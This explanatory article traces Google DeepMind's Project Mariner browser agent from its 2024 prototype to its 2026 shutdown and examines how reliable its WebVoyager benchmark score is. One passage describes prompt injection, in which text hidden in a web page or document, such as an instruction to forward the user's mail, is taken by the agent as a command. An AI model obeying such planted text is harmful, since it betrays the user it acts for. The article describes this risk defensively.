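# Project Mariner: Google DeepMind's browser-controlling agent and its path into Gemini

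## What Project Mariner was and how it worked

Project Mariner was a research prototype from Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, that used a Gemini model to operate a web browser for its user. Google unveiled it on 11 December 2024 as a Chrome extension. The user typed a request in ordinary language, and the software clicked, typed and scrolled through websites to carry it out. The agent moved to Google's servers in May 2025. Google closed the prototype on 4 May 2026, saying that the technology was now part of other products.

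Project Mariner was a browser agent, an AI system that carries out tasks by operating web pages itself. Browser agents rely on a more general ability that developers call computer use, in which a model views the screen through screenshots and operates software much as a person would.

### Why an agent would use pages made for people

Programs usually communicate through an application programming interface (API), a fixed set of commands that one program offers to others. If a grocery chain offered an API for its shopping cart, an assistant could add six onions with a single command, without having to find a button. But many tasks have no API. In *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* (October 2025), Google gave this as its reason for building agents that work on the visible page, saying that people still do much of their digital work by filling in forms, choosing from dropdown menus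 and using sites behind a login.

*Agentic Web* (2025) lists Mariner among its examples of agents that act as web users and contrasts these agents with systems built on APIs. An agent that works from the screen can use any site with a visual interface, but it is slower, breaks more easily and needs more computing power, because the model has to interpret an image and work out where to click at every step.

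Mariner worked from screenshots of web pages, though browsers also keep a structured record of each page's text, links and buttons, called the document object model (DOM). Some developers would have expected Google to use the DOM for speed. Jaclyn Konzelmann, the Google product director responsible for Mariner, said in Sequoia Capital's 2025 interview *Google I/O Afterparty* that her team chose screenshots because it wanted a skill that would carry over to software other than websites. She called the choice a bet that the team would revise if it made sense to. Google has since extended computer use beyond the browser. In November 2026, *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac* (Friedman, 2026) announced that the Gemini app for Mac could operate apps as well as websites.

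### From Project Jarvis to the December announcement

Konzelmann says work on the prototype began soon after Google's developer conference in May 2024. Her group at Google Labs, the company's unit for experimental products, had just handed its developer tools to another team and was free to explore agents that take actions.

The public first heard of the project in October 2024, when The Information published Erin Woo's article *Google Preps AI That Takes Over Computers*. She reported that Google was developing software that would take over a person's browser to gather research, buy a product or book a flight. Three people with direct knowledge of the product told her it was code-named Project Jarvis. Two of them said a preview could come as early as December, alongside the next major Gemini model. Anthropic, a rival AI company, had announced a similar feature for its Claude models that same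 week.

According to Android Authority's *Google's secret tool that browses the web for you* (2024), Google itself then exposed an internal version of Jarvis, which appeared briefly on the Chrome extension store in early November. Some people managed to download it, but it did not seem to work. When Mariner came out a month later, a person familiar with the matter confirmed that it was the same project as Jarvis, according to Engadget's *Jarvis, Google's web-browsing AI, is now officially known as Project Mariner*.

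Google officially unveiled Mariner as part of the Gemini 2.0 launch. In *Introducing Gemini 2.0* (2024), Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, and Koray Kavukcuoglu, its chief technology officer, described Mariner as an early prototype and reported a score of 83.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on live websites. They presented it alongside Project Astra, an assistant that talks with users about what their phone's camera shows, and Jules, an agent for programmers.

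Google gave the extension only to a small, hand-picked group of "trusted testers" and named no date for a wider release. Helen King, Google DeepMind's senior director of responsibility, acknowledged in Fast Company Middle East's *Google’s new AI projects aren’t ready for the masses yet. Good!* that the testers so far were mostly people already familiar with AI, and that Google also needed to hear from the broader public.

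### One cycle of the agent

Google never described the December 2024 version in technical detail, but its main steps are clear from the announcement and journalists' reports. A fuller description of the same kind of loop came in October 2025 with the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. 9to5Google's *‘Gemini 2.5 Computer Use’ model enters preview with strong web, Android performance* identified it as the model then powering Mariner.

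The user typed a request in Chrome's side panel, next to the web page. The extension then took a screenshot of the browser window and sent it to Gemini in Google's cloud, as TechCrunch reported at the launch. Gemini interpreted the image together with the request, which required recognising, for example, that one rectangle was a search box and another an advertisement. It also broke the request into steps, which the side panel displayed as a list.

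Gemini then chose a single action and sent the extension an instruction. In the 2024 version, the extension carried out the instruction by clicking, scrolling or entering text in the page. It then took a new screenshot of the changed page, and the cycle repeated until the task was complete. In the 2025 model, the instruction is typically a function call, a short structured command that names an action such as clicking or typing, and a program on the user's side executes it.

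A screenshot shows only what is on the page at that moment. When an agent goes from a recipe page to a supermarket's website, it can no longer see the ingredients, so it needs a record of what it has read and done. The 2025 model receives a history of recent actions along with each new screenshot and the original request. Google did not explain how the 2024 version kept its record.

It is also unclear how much of a page the first version read as code. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu wrote that it could understand pixels as well as "web elements like text, code, images and forms". Konzelmann, speaking five months later about the updated prototype, described a system that worked from screenshots rather than the DOM. The December version may have used both, or the announcement may have meant only code that was visible on the screen.

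The design of the loop makes the agent vulnerable to prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats text from a third party, such as a web page or email, as an instruction. The model takes in the user's request together with the contents of the page, which a stranger may have written. An attacker might hide an instruction in a document to forward the user's mail. Google acknowledged the danger at launch and said it was training the model to prioritize the user's instructions.

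### Two demonstrations

Journalists who visited Google before the launch watched Konzelmann's team use Mariner for grocery shopping. A Google employee opened a recipe for salmon teriyaki in Google Docs, opened the side panel and typed "Add all the veggies from this recipe to my Safeway cart". According to The Verge's *Google’s AI enters its ‘agentic era’* (2024), Mariner took over the browser, listed its planned steps and checked off each one as it finished. It went to the website of the American supermarket chain Safeway, searched for green onions and the other vegetables, and added them to the cart. The user had to make the purchase.

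The job took several minutes. TechCrunch's reporter noted a delay of about five seconds between cursor movements and saw the agent stop to ask the user questions in the side panel. These delays add up, since finding one vegetable can take a click on the search box, some typing, a scroll and another click. At five seconds each, sixty such actions take five minutes. The Verge's reporter thought shopping by hand would probably have been faster. Konzelmann raised the issue herself, calling speed "the elephant in the room".

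Google showed the second task in a video. Xataka On's *Google Flexes Its Muscles, Unveiling an Impressive AI Agent* recounts that Konzelmann asked Mariner to find contact details for four outdoor companies, starting from a spreadsheet. This is a harder test of memory than the shopping trip because the agent has to retain the list of companies and each result as it moves between sites. Engadget pointed out that Konzelmann worded her request very carefully and explicitly told the agent to "memorize" and "remember" parts of it. Mariner took almost 12 minutes, or about three minutes per company.

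Google chose both tasks, and the visiting journalists saw carefully controlled sessions with Google staff. The demonstrations therefore show that the agent could finish such tasks and roughly how long it took, but not how often it failed. Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu acknowledged that the prototype was "not always accurate and slow to complete tasks today", but expected rapid improvement. Konzelmann told the New York Times much the same, in a report that the Oman Observer carried as *Google unveils AI agent that can use websites on its own*. The Times added that an agent's errors are more serious than a chatbot's, which may have no consequences, because a wrong click does something on a real website.

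### The argument over the active tab

The first version of Mariner could type, scroll and click only in the browser's active tab. Users had to wait while it worked.

Kavukcuoglu told TechCrunch that this was deliberate, so that users could see what the agent was doing as it worked. Konzelmann told The Verge that the agent was slow partly because of technical limits and partly by design. At such an early stage, she said, it helped people to be able to watch the agent and to pause or stop it at any moment. Harry McCracken of Fast Company Middle East imagined a confused agent accidentally buying 10,000 onions, and thought it was just as well that Mariner could not yet place an order.

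The objection is that an assistant saves no time if it ties up both the browser and the user. The Verge's reporter compared the experience to leaning over the agent's shoulder while it used your computer. Google's testers came to agree. Konzelmann told Sequoia Capital that they were delighted at first to see the cursor move by itself, but soon asked for their browser back.

The testers' other requests bear more directly on Kavukcuoglu's argument. At the end of each task, Mariner saved the whole conversation, which could be long. Users asked for a short summary instead, so they could check whether the agent had done the job correctly. They still wanted oversight, but they wanted to inspect the result rather than watch the process. That is reasonable for a shopping cart, because the user can remove an unwanted item. It is a poorer safeguard for a message or a payment, which has already been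 sent by the time the user checks.

In May 2025, Google dropped the active-tab requirement and moved each task to a virtual machine, a simulated computer running on a provider's servers, which left the user's own browser free. Users could still watch the agent in a full-screen view, pause it or take over. The change weakens the original case for the active tab, since it showed that Google could let users watch without requiring them to. Kavukcuoglu's reason makes more sense as a precaution for a first test, when nobody outside the company had much experience with how the agent behaved.

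### What Google did not publish

Google released neither Mariner's code nor a technical paper about it. *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025) is the most systematic outside record of what Google left undisclosed. It presents a public database of AI agents, hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and built from public information and correspondence with developers. The entry for Mariner describes the early version, when it was still behind a waitlist. It lists the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training), data, code and scaffolding as closed. Scaffolding is the software around a model that feeds it screenshots and carries out its instructions, so in Mariner's case it includes most of the cycle described above. The entry lists documentation as "Unavailable", and its only source on the agent's planning and memory is a demonstration.

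Casper and colleagues recorded no published safety evaluation of Project Mariner and no outside red-teaming, which is testing by people who try to make a system misbehave. They also found that developers across the field generally said plenty about what their agents could do but little about how they managed the risks.

The index entry lists Mariner's guardrails as "Unknown", although Google had announced two in December 2024: the active-tab limit and a request for confirmation before sensitive actions such as purchases. Google had also said that it was carrying out risk assessments and safety evaluations on its prototypes. A blank in the index therefore means that the compilers found no usable documentation, and Google may well have done unpublished work. Outsiders could not check that work or measure how often the agent misread a page or clicked in the wrong place.

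## From Chrome extension to Gemini feature, and the shutdown of 2026

Google opened Mariner to paying customers on 20 May 2025, at its I/O developer conference. The agent's browsers now ran on virtual machines in Google's cloud, and a user could run up to 10 tasks at once if there was enough capacity. According to Google's help page, *How to use Project Mariner*, users had to be adults in the United States with a personal Google AI Ultra subscription. Ultra cost $249.99 a month, according to a PCMag report excerpted in APH Networks' *Google Closes Project Mariner, Web Browsing AI Shut Down Earlier This Week* (2026). Google still described Mariner as an early research prototype.

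### One task, from request to playback

The user opened Mariner's website and typed a detailed description of the task. Google's sample request was to book a flight from San Francisco to Singapore for the following Friday on Google Flights. Once the user clicked "Start Task", the site showed a live view of the remote browser and a running list of the agent's steps. The user could let the agent work, pause it, cancel the task or take direct control of the remote browser.

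When Mariner needed the user's input, such as a choice between several flights that fit the request, it paused and listed the task under "Needs attention". The user clicked "Review", typed an answer and submitted it, and the agent resumed automatically. Nobody could watch ten running tasks at once, so this list was the main way of bringing the user back. It worked only when the agent detected that it needed help, so an agent that had misread the date would continue without alerting the user.

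Finished tasks moved to a list called "Ended", where users could read the result or replay the agent's actions. They could also replay a task while it was still running, and share a replay through a link that anyone could open. The replay showed a blank screen for the periods when the user had taken control, so passwords typed then were not visible.

### Teach and repeat

A user could also show Mariner a task instead of describing it. This required the Chrome extension, which Google had kept as a companion to the website. The user chose "Demo a task", shared a window and did the task while explaining their thinking aloud. Mariner then turned the recording into a written list of steps, which the user could correct before launching the task on a virtual machine.

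If the run succeeded, Mariner saved the procedure. The user could then reorder the steps, rewrite them or change details that the site marked in blue, such as a link. Someone who had taught the agent to order the ingredients for one recipe could paste in a link to another recipe and run the procedure again.

Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai (2025), said in *Google I/O 2025* that a user could show Mariner a task once and it would learn plans for similar ones. Judging by the help page, this learning was modest. The agent seems to have kept a plan in words and presumably worked out each click afresh from the screen. A traditional macro replays recorded clicks and can fail when a button moves. An instruction such as "open the cart" still makes sense after a shop redesigns its site, although the agent may misinterpret it.

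### What changed when the browser moved

Testers who had asked for their browser back could now use it while Mariner worked. Konzelmann told Sequoia Capital that she once came home from an errand, gave Mariner three chores and went back to the document she was working on. Another time, she asked it to plan the party bags for her daughter's fourth birthday. Mariner chose five items, found a shop link for each and kept track of the links until the end, so she didn't have to copy them into a document.

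The move also separated Mariner from the open tabs, logged-in accounts and saved passwords in people's own browsers, since a new browser on a server has none of these. The companion extension partly made up for this because it had access to the user's open tabs. Someone reading a chicken recipe could select that tab and ask Mariner to add the ingredients to an Instacart order, and Mariner would open the same page on its virtual machine.

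That works for a public recipe, but an email inbox needs a login. In one task advertised on Google DeepMind's *Project Mariner* page, the agent looked up a recent furniture order in the user's inbox, then went to Taskrabbit to find someone to assemble it. On a virtual machine, the user would presumably have had to sign in first.

Konzelmann already had another arrangement in mind, in which the agent would work in the background on the user's own device. She said this would be important for certain tasks.

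### Into Search, the developer API and the Gemini app

Google announced Mariner's move into other products on the same day as the redesign, under the heading "Project Mariner → Agent Mode" in the published version of Pichai's speech. Headings of the same form introduced two other prototypes. Project Starline, a 3D video-calling system, became Google Beam, and Project Astra's camera and screen-sharing features went into Gemini Live. A year before closing Mariner, Google was thus presenting it as an early stage of a product.

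Search was the first to get a working version. In *AI in Search*, also from I/O 2025, Google promised to bring Mariner's abilities to AI Mode, the part of Google Search that answers long questions and follow-ups. Google's example was a request for two affordable tickets to a Cincinnati Reds baseball game. AI Mode would compare hundreds of options and fill in forms, and the user would complete the purchase.

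The first release, on 21 August 2025, covered restaurant reservations. AI Mode looked for free tables across several booking sites and gave the user a link to finish the reservation. Only AI Ultra subscribers in the United States who had switched on an experiment could use it. Stein (2025) wrote in *AI Mode in Search gets new agentic features and expands globally* that the feature used "the live web browsing capabilities of Project Mariner" together with direct connections to partners and Google's own data on places. Stein did not specify how much of the work the browser agent did, and a direct connection to a booking service could supply the same table times.

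Most developers had to wait a little longer for access. Pichai said in May that Automation Anywhere and UiPath, which sell software for automating office work, were already building with Mariner's computer-use abilities, and that Google would release them more widely in the summer. Google released the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model as a public preview on 7 October and said that versions of it had been powering Mariner, some features of AI Mode and a testing agent in Firebase, its platform for app developers. This shared model is the firmest technical link between Mariner and the later products.

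With the model available, other companies could build agents like Mariner and choose which actions to allow. Google's teams were using the model to test software interfaces. Google had designed it mainly for browsers and reported promising results on phones, but said it was not yet optimized for desktop operating systems.

Pichai had named the Gemini app as the destination in his heading. He described an Agent Mode that would help someone look for an apartment by finding listings on sites such as Zillow, adjusting the filters and scheduling a tour. It would access the listings through the Model Context Protocol, a standard introduced by Anthropic that lets AI agents use other services directly. Google was already planning to combine an agent that works on visible pages with connections meant for software.

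The feature that reached subscribers was called Gemini Agent. It launched with the Gemini 3 model, which PPC Land's *Google launches Gemini 3 with generative UI for dynamic search experiences* dates to 18 November 2025, and Google's *The latest AI news we announced in November* (2025) confirms the month. Google's announcement, *Gemini 3 brings upgraded smarts and new capabilities to the Gemini app*, does not mention Agent Mode but describes the same kind of assistant in the same app. AI Ultra subscribers in the US got Gemini Agent first, on the web.

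In one sample request, a user asked Gemini Agent to help book a mid-size SUV for under $80 a day, using details from their email. The agent would find the flight information, compare rental cars and prepare the booking. Live web browsing was only one of its tools, alongside Gmail, Calendar and Deep Research, Google's feature for compiling long reports.

Google wrote that it had built Gemini Agent on "insights from Project Mariner". This claim is looser than Stein's about AI Mode, because "insights" could mean shared code or lessons about what testers liked.

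### Auto browse and the missing credit

Auto browse, a feature of Gemini in Chrome, is the product most like the original Mariner. It carries out multi-step tasks in the user's own browser, and the user makes requests in a side panel, as Mariner's first testers did. Google launched it on 28 January 2026 for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers in the United States, with a daily limit on use, according to 9to5Google (2026).

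Parisa Tabriz, the head of Chrome, wrote in *The new era of browsing* that testers had used auto browse to collect tax documents, get quotes from plumbers and check whether they had paid their bills. Many such tasks require an account. With the user's permission, auto browse can sign in through Google's password manager, which avoids much of the trouble the cloud version had with logins.

Tabriz wrote that Gemini 3 was behind the new features and did not mention Mariner. Roth (2026) noted in *Google shuts down Project Mariner* that Google does not say whether Mariner powers auto browse. Some circumstantial evidence suggests a connection. While discussing Mariner in his speech, Pichai said that Google was starting to bring agentic capabilities to Chrome, Search and the Gemini app. Google later credited Mariner for the features in Search and the Gemini app, so the one in Chrome probably has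 the same origin. But auto browse's resemblance to Mariner alone doesn't prove this, since several companies were building similar browser agents by then.

### The shutdown

In March 2026, Maxwell Zeff reported in Wired that Google had moved some of Mariner's staff to higher-priority projects. According to The Decoder's *Google pulls back on browser AI*, Google confirmed the changes but stressed that it would use the team's expertise in other products, including Gemini Agent.

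Google shut down Mariner on Monday, 4 May 2026. PCMag reported that Google gave no warning. In a notice on the landing page, Google said that Mariner's "technology voyaged to other Google products" and suggested Gemini Agent for complex tasks. Google did not immediately answer The Verge's request for comment, and Roth speculated that the company was making room for new AI features at that month's I/O.

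### Absorption or retreat

Many commentators saw the shutdown as part of a wider retreat from browser agents. Android Authority's *Google quietly kills Project Mariner as the AI agent race shifts gears* (2026) argued that these agents were still expensive, slow and prone to errors.

Meanwhile, other kinds of agent had become popular. Anthropic's Claude Code works through typed commands and can write programs and change files. OpenClaw is a personal agent that runs on a user's computer or a hosted server. Search Engine Journal's *Why New Google-Agent May Be A Pivot Related To OpenClaw Trend* explains that OpenClaw works with models from different companies and can put one agent in charge of a team of specialists. These agents can do much of their work without finding buttons on a page, so they are useful for jobs that a browser agent would do slowly or not at all.

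Google's rivals seemed to be reaching the same conclusion. The Decoder wrote that OpenAI was effectively abandoning its own browser-based product, ChatGPT Agent, which had launched with four million weekly paying users. MediaPost described browser agents as struggling while the industry moved towards OpenClaw and Claude Code. On this account, the staff changes are better evidence of Google's priorities than its farewell notice, because a company that thought browser agents were its next big product would be unlikely to move people off the team and then close the service without warning.

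According to Google, Mariner had done its job as a research prototype. By May 2026, the idea it tested was in products with far more users than an experiment for Ultra subscribers could have. The chronology supports this account. Google announced the transfer in May 2025, then publicly credited Mariner for AI Mode that August and for Gemini Agent that November. All of this came months before Wired reported the staff changes, so Google can't have invented the account afterwards to excuse a failure.

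Google already wanted an agent that could do more than browse before OpenClaw launched in late 2025. Earlier that year, Konzelmann said that Mariner's abilities would spread to the Gemini app and AI Mode, that working only through a browser was a limitation, and that a good agent needed memory and the judgement to call on other tools. OpenClaw's success may have sped Google up, but her comments also make it less likely that rivals forced a change of direction.

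Google's account is vague about what moved. When it announced Gemini Agent and auto browse, Google mentioned neither teach and repeat nor running ten tasks at once, two of the main attractions of the cloud version. Subscribers with saved procedures could not have told from the word "voyaged" whether those procedures would carry over.

After shutting down Mariner, Google announced in late October 2026 that it would also end Jules, the coding agent it had unveiled alongside Mariner in December 2024. *Google kills off Jules, its AI coding agent* (Hale, 2026) noted that Jules had lasted less than two years. In a statement carried by the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*推出不到两年，谷歌关闭AI编程智能体Jules*, 2026), the Jules team said it was bringing what it had learned into Antigravity, Google's AI coding platform, to create a single product.

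That was clearly not a retreat from coding agents. Google evidently closes prototypes even in areas where it is still investing, so the end of Mariner is weak evidence that the company had lost interest in browser agents. The comparison is less useful for judging priorities, because coding agents got a dedicated platform, whereas browser agents became a feature of Chrome and one tool among several in Gemini.

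### What Google released afterwards

Google continued to expand its browser features after May 2026, which suggests it was not abandoning browser agents. Auto browse reached Android phones in the United States on 18 August, again for Pro and Ultra subscribers (Sood, 2026, *Android users just got one of Chrome's biggest Gemini upgrades*). On 7 October, Hindustan Times' *Google Chrome can turn your desktop or Android device into an agentic* (2026) reported the launch of Gemini in Chrome for Android users in India. The basic assistant was free there, but auto browse still required a Pro or Ultra subscription (Kanchwala, 2026, *Gemini In Google Chrome Now Live On Android In India*).

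The latest expansion came on 4 December. *Chrome's auto browse feature is coming to the cheaper AI Plus tier* (McNeal, 2026) reported that Google was extending auto browse to AI Plus subscribers in the United States and India. In May 2025, only Americans on a $249.99 plan could use Google's browser agent.

These releases show that Google did not give up on agents that click through websites, as the strongest version of the retreat argument claimed. They don't settle whether many people want such an agent, and the commentators' complaint in the spring was partly about demand. Millions of people could have the feature in their browsers without using it regularly.

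Gemini Spark, Google's agent for longer tasks that continue in the background, further supports the commentators' view. It gained Chrome browsing on 3 August 2026. Bonk (2026), in *Gemini Spark now has Chrome web-browsing capabilities*, reported that it can use a person's logged-in accounts and saved passwords. TechRadar's *I tried Gemini Spark in Chrome and it's the perfect AI* adds that it keeps working if the user closes the browser. It requires a Pro or Ultra subscription and a Windows or Mac computer.

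Spark is closer to the personal agents that commentators had predicted than to Mariner, because Google added browsing to an assistant that already existed for other work. But it combines the main strengths of Mariner's two versions, since it can access the user's own accounts and work without the user watching.

On 19 November, Friedman announced computer use for the Gemini app on Mac. Thirteen months earlier, Google had said its computer-use model was not yet optimized for desktop systems. The Mac release fits Konzelmann's reason for choosing screenshots and makes it unlikely that Google had lost faith in agents that work through the screen.

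## What the WebVoyager score shows

Google published few measurements of Mariner's performance. The best known is its score of 83.5% on the WebVoyager benchmark, which Hassabis and Kavukcuoglu called state of the art in December 2024. An agent with that score fails about one in six of the benchmark's tasks. If the later cloud version had failed at the same rate, a user running ten such tasks at once could have expected one or two to fail.

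The 83.5% score was for Mariner working as a single agent. *Emergence WebVoyager* (Akkil, Allaham and colleagues, 2026) also lists 90.5% for a version that used tree search. With tree search, the agent tries several actions from the same page, estimates which resulting page is most promising and continues from there. If that route fails, it goes back and tries another.

*Tree Search for Language Model Agents* reports that this method raised the success rate of an agent using OpenAI's GPT-4o from about 19% to 26.4% on VisualWebArena, a set of simulated websites. The extra attempts take time and computing power, and some steps on a real website, such as sending a message, can't be undone. Google did not publish its search method or say that Mariner's testers had it, so 83.5% is the better guide to what they used.

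The AI Agent Index also lists a score of 84% on ScreenSpot, which tests whether a model can find the right place to click on a screenshot. This score is similar to Mariner's WebVoyager result but measures a much narrower skill. If each click in a ten-click task had an 84% chance of being right, and no mistake could be corrected, the agent would finish only about 17% of such tasks. Mariner's WebVoyager score is much higher than that, which suggests that it could recover from bad clicks, or that most of the clicks it needed were easier than ScreenSpot's. Small open models have since passed 84% on ScreenSpot. In *MolmoWeb*, Gupta, Wolters and colleagues report 88.7% for a model they trained specifically for this skill.

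### How the benchmark works

*WebVoyager* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests agents on 643 tasks across 15 popular websites, including Amazon, Booking.com, ESPN and three of Google's own services. The researchers started with tasks from an older benchmark, Mind2Web, had GPT-4 Turbo write more in the same style, and checked the results by hand. In one task, the agent has to find the Apple store nearest to a given zip code that has a particular iPad cover available for pickup.

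Only 22.3% of the tasks have an answer that He and colleagues considered stable. The rest are open-ended, have many acceptable answers or depend on changing information such as flight prices. Human judges therefore used the agent's screenshots and actions to decide whether it had completed each task. The researchers also tried GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, as an automatic judge, and it agreed with the human judges 85.3% of the time.

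The WebVoyager benchmark was introduced with an agent of the same name, which completed 59.1% of the tasks, compared with 30.8% for a version of GPT-4 that had web browsing and other tools. Less than a year later, Mariner scored 83.5%.

The benchmark leaves out websites that require a login or use CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that keep out bots. A high score is therefore no evidence that Mariner could find a furniture order in someone's inbox, a task Google later advertised. The score also treats all failures alike, whether the agent gave up or confidently returned a wrong answer. He and colleagues attributed about a fifth of the failures they examined in their own agent to hallucination, which often produced answers that looked correct, so users could easily miss the mistakes.

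### The case for Google's figure

WebVoyager has an advantage over tests on copied or simulated websites because the agent has to cope with pop-ups, advertisements and pages that change without notice. Google was also careful in judging the results. According to Akkil and colleagues, three people assessed each of Mariner's attempts and the majority decided. Several competing results relied on the judgment of a single person or a language model.

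Mariner's human-judged score avoids two problems that can inflate WebVoyager results. The first is that automatic judges can be too generous. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *An Illusion of Progress?*, compared WebVoyager's automatic method with human verdicts on newer agents. With GPT-4o as the judge, the two agreed only about 74% of the time, well below the figure He and colleagues had reported. The judge often accepted false claims in an agent's final answer. The second problem is selective human review. Browser Use, a company that makes browser agents, combined automatic judging with human review for its 89% score, but its reviewers rechecked only the tasks marked as failed or unknown, so they could turn failures into successes but never the reverse.

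### Tasks that a web search can answer

Even with accurate judging, a high WebVoyager score can reflect easy tasks. Xue and colleagues built a deliberately simple agent that wrote a Google query, opened one of the results and checked whether the answer was there, without doing anything else on the website. It succeeded on 51% of 100 tasks sampled from all 15 WebVoyager sites.

A quick search is often a sensible way for an agent to find an answer, but Google used the score as evidence that Mariner could operate websites, and about half the benchmark requires very little of that. If Mariner solved every task that the search agent could, it would still have needed to solve about two-thirds of the others to reach 83.5% overall. That is a good result for the time, though less impressive than the headline score. This estimate is rough because Google did not use exactly the same set of tasks.

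Xue and colleagues built Online-Mind2Web as a harder replacement, with 300 tasks on 136 live websites. They checked 650 tasks from the original Mind2Web and found that 47% were invalid or had outdated solutions. They kept 167 good ones, rewrote 24, took 34 from a related benchmark and wrote 75 new ones. They graded difficulty by the number of steps a person needed, and counted tasks of 11 or more steps as hard. The simple search agent solved 22% of a 100-task sample, but only about 3% of the hard tasks.

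They then tested six agents, and at least two people judged each attempt. OpenAI's browser agent, Operator, scored highest at 61.3%, compared with the 87% OpenAI had reported for it on WebVoyager. Browser Use's agent scored 30.0%, compared with the 89% the company had reported on WebVoyager. Most of Operator's errors involved filters and sorting, such as setting the wrong price range. These are controls that an agent can avoid by using a web search.

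Xue and colleagues changed the rules as well as the tasks by telling the agents not to use Google Search, so these gaps don't measure exaggeration alone. They also didn't test Mariner, which was then available only to testers chosen by Google.

### Which tasks Google counted

Some WebVoyager tasks are also too old to complete. More than 75 contain fixed dates, including hotel bookings for nights in 2023. Its creators have not kept the benchmark up to date, so each company has decided for itself which tasks to change or drop.

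Akkil and colleagues had two people examine each of the 643 tasks for their audit, and estimated that about 15% hardly needed a browser agent. A language model might be able to answer these from its training data or with a simple search, as with a task to find the men's 100-metre world record. They also found that companies had handled outdated tasks very differently. Browser Use removed 55 tasks as "impossible", although many were only difficult. Skyvern, another maker of browser agents, made some tasks easier, for instance by accepting a cookie recipe with 4.5 stars when the original task required five.

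Google removed "obsolete" tasks before testing Mariner, but Akkil and colleagues could not establish how many. Their survey includes a version of Agent-E, a browser agent from Emergence AI, that scored 81.2% on all 643 tasks in 2024, or about 522 successes. If Google removed just 18 tasks, Mariner's 83.5% would also be about 522 successes. Google's claim that Mariner was state of the art could therefore have depended on which tasks it left out.

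Akkil and colleagues then wrote a revised benchmark of 535 tasks. Each task specifies the website the agent must use and sets any dates relative to the day of the test. The agent gets another attempt only when something outside its control goes wrong, such as a site outage. Operator scored 68.6%. It completed every task on Apple's website but only 35% of those on Booking.com.

That result supports the complaint that a single average leaves out a lot, but it is not a corrected version of OpenAI's 87%, because Akkil and colleagues had replaced easy tasks with harder ones, which would lower almost any agent's score. Most of them also worked for Emergence AI, whose Agent-E competes with the products in their survey. Their study and the one by Xue and colleagues both give good reasons to expect that Mariner's score was inflated, but neither tested Mariner, so they don't show by how much.

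### The nearest evidence, from a later model

The closest available substitute is the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model. Google had used versions of it in Mariner by October 2025, so its results are more relevant to the later cloud service than to the December 2024 extension.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) reports that the model scored 88.9% on WebVoyager in Google's own run and 79.9% in a test by Browserbase, a company that runs browsers in the cloud. OpenAI's model scored 61.0% in the Browserbase test, compared with the 87.0% that OpenAI had reported. On Online-Mind2Web, Google's model scored 69.0% in Google's run and 65.7% in Browserbase's.

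Browserbase designed its test to run every company's model on the same tasks and websites on the same day. According to its *Training & evaluating browser agents*, all the models also had the same time limits and maximum number of steps. Browserbase was not neutral, because it was Google DeepMind's partner and had helped train the new model. But it let others look for bias by publishing 3,772 human-checked attempts, including the failures, while Google published nothing comparable for Mariner.

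Gupta and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for AI, also ran Google's model. Their results make the picture less tidy:

| | Google's own run | Browserbase | Gupta and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager | 88.9% | 79.9% | 88.6% |
| Online-Mind2Web | 69.0% | 65.7% | 53.7% |
| Judges | Three people per task | People | Language models |

Outside tests do not always produce lower scores. The 88.6% score nearly matches Google's figure, but it comes from the GPT-4o judging method that Xue and colleagues found too generous. The 53.7% score may be too low, because that benchmark's automatic judge was stricter than human judges on all six agents that Xue and colleagues tested.

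The model still scored at least 14 points higher on WebVoyager than on Online-Mind2Web in all three runs. Mariner would probably have shown a similar pattern, since nothing about its design suggests that it would do better on the harder benchmark. The 9-point difference between Google's and Browserbase's WebVoyager results is less useful, because subtracting it from Mariner's 83.5% would assume that Google had tested Mariner with the same tasks and settings ten months earlier.

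Princeton University's *Online Mind2Web* leaderboard lists 26.67% for Gemini 2.0 Flash, a model from Mariner's own generation. The model was running in SeeAct, an agent built by academic researchers. This result is poor evidence about Mariner, because the software around a model can greatly affect its score. The same leaderboard lists 28.33% for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while Anthropic's own computer-use system for Claude 3.7 scored 56.3% in the tests by Xue and colleagues.

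### 497 successes out of how many?

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Additional Information* (2025) explains how Google arrived at the 88.9% score. Google moved outdated dates in the tasks into the future and removed tasks that were still impossible, which left 559 of the original 643. The model had one attempt at each task, and three people judged the result.

A score of 88.9% on 559 tasks is about 497 successes. Divided by all 643 tasks, the same 497 successes come to 77%.

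The lower figure is an imperfect measure of skill because it counts all 84 removed tasks as failures, including some that no one could complete. One asked for the price of a purple iPhone 14 Plus that was no longer available, and an agent that correctly reports this hasn't shown a lack of skill.

The 88.9% score is accurate only if Google removed no tasks that a better agent could have completed. Readers can't check this because Google's notes give the number of removed tasks but don't list them. Browser Use's 55 "impossible" tasks show how easily a difficult task can be labeled impossible, even when nobody intends to cheat. Google DeepMind acknowledged in the same notes that "self-reported results are difficult to compare" because companies run the benchmark at different times and exclude different tasks.

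Even this calculation is impossible for Mariner, because the number of removed tasks is unknown. Google probably had fewer to remove in December 2024, when less of the benchmark had gone out of date.

### Current scores

Mariner's result is now well behind the leaders, in twelfth place on Steel.dev's *WebVoyager* leaderboard, which was last updated in March 2026. Alumnium is first with 98.5%, and Surfer 2, from the French company H Company, is second with 97.1%. Besides screenshots, Alumnium reads the accessibility tree, a structured description of the page that browsers provide for screen readers. Konzelmann's team had chosen not to use that kind of structured information.

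Agents have improved even faster on Online-Mind2Web, which was meant to be a harder benchmark. The best agent that Xue and colleagues tested in 2025 scored 61.3%. Steel.dev's *Browser Agent Leaderboards* shows Browser Use Cloud leading with 97.0%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with 93.0%. Some of the tasks require more than a web search. In *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research*, Müller gives the example of finding the cheapest package of flights, hotel and rental car for two adults and a six-year-old, with free breakfast and a spa.

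The exact order of the leaders means little, since Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* warns that scores can depend heavily on whether people or software judged them. Still, a change of judge is unlikely to explain a rise from 61% to 97%. Xue and colleagues' general doubts about browser agents are out of date, but their criticism of WebVoyager as a test still holds. The best agents now score close to 100% on both benchmarks, so neither benchmark can distinguish much between them.

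## Confirmation steps and the dispute over prompt injection

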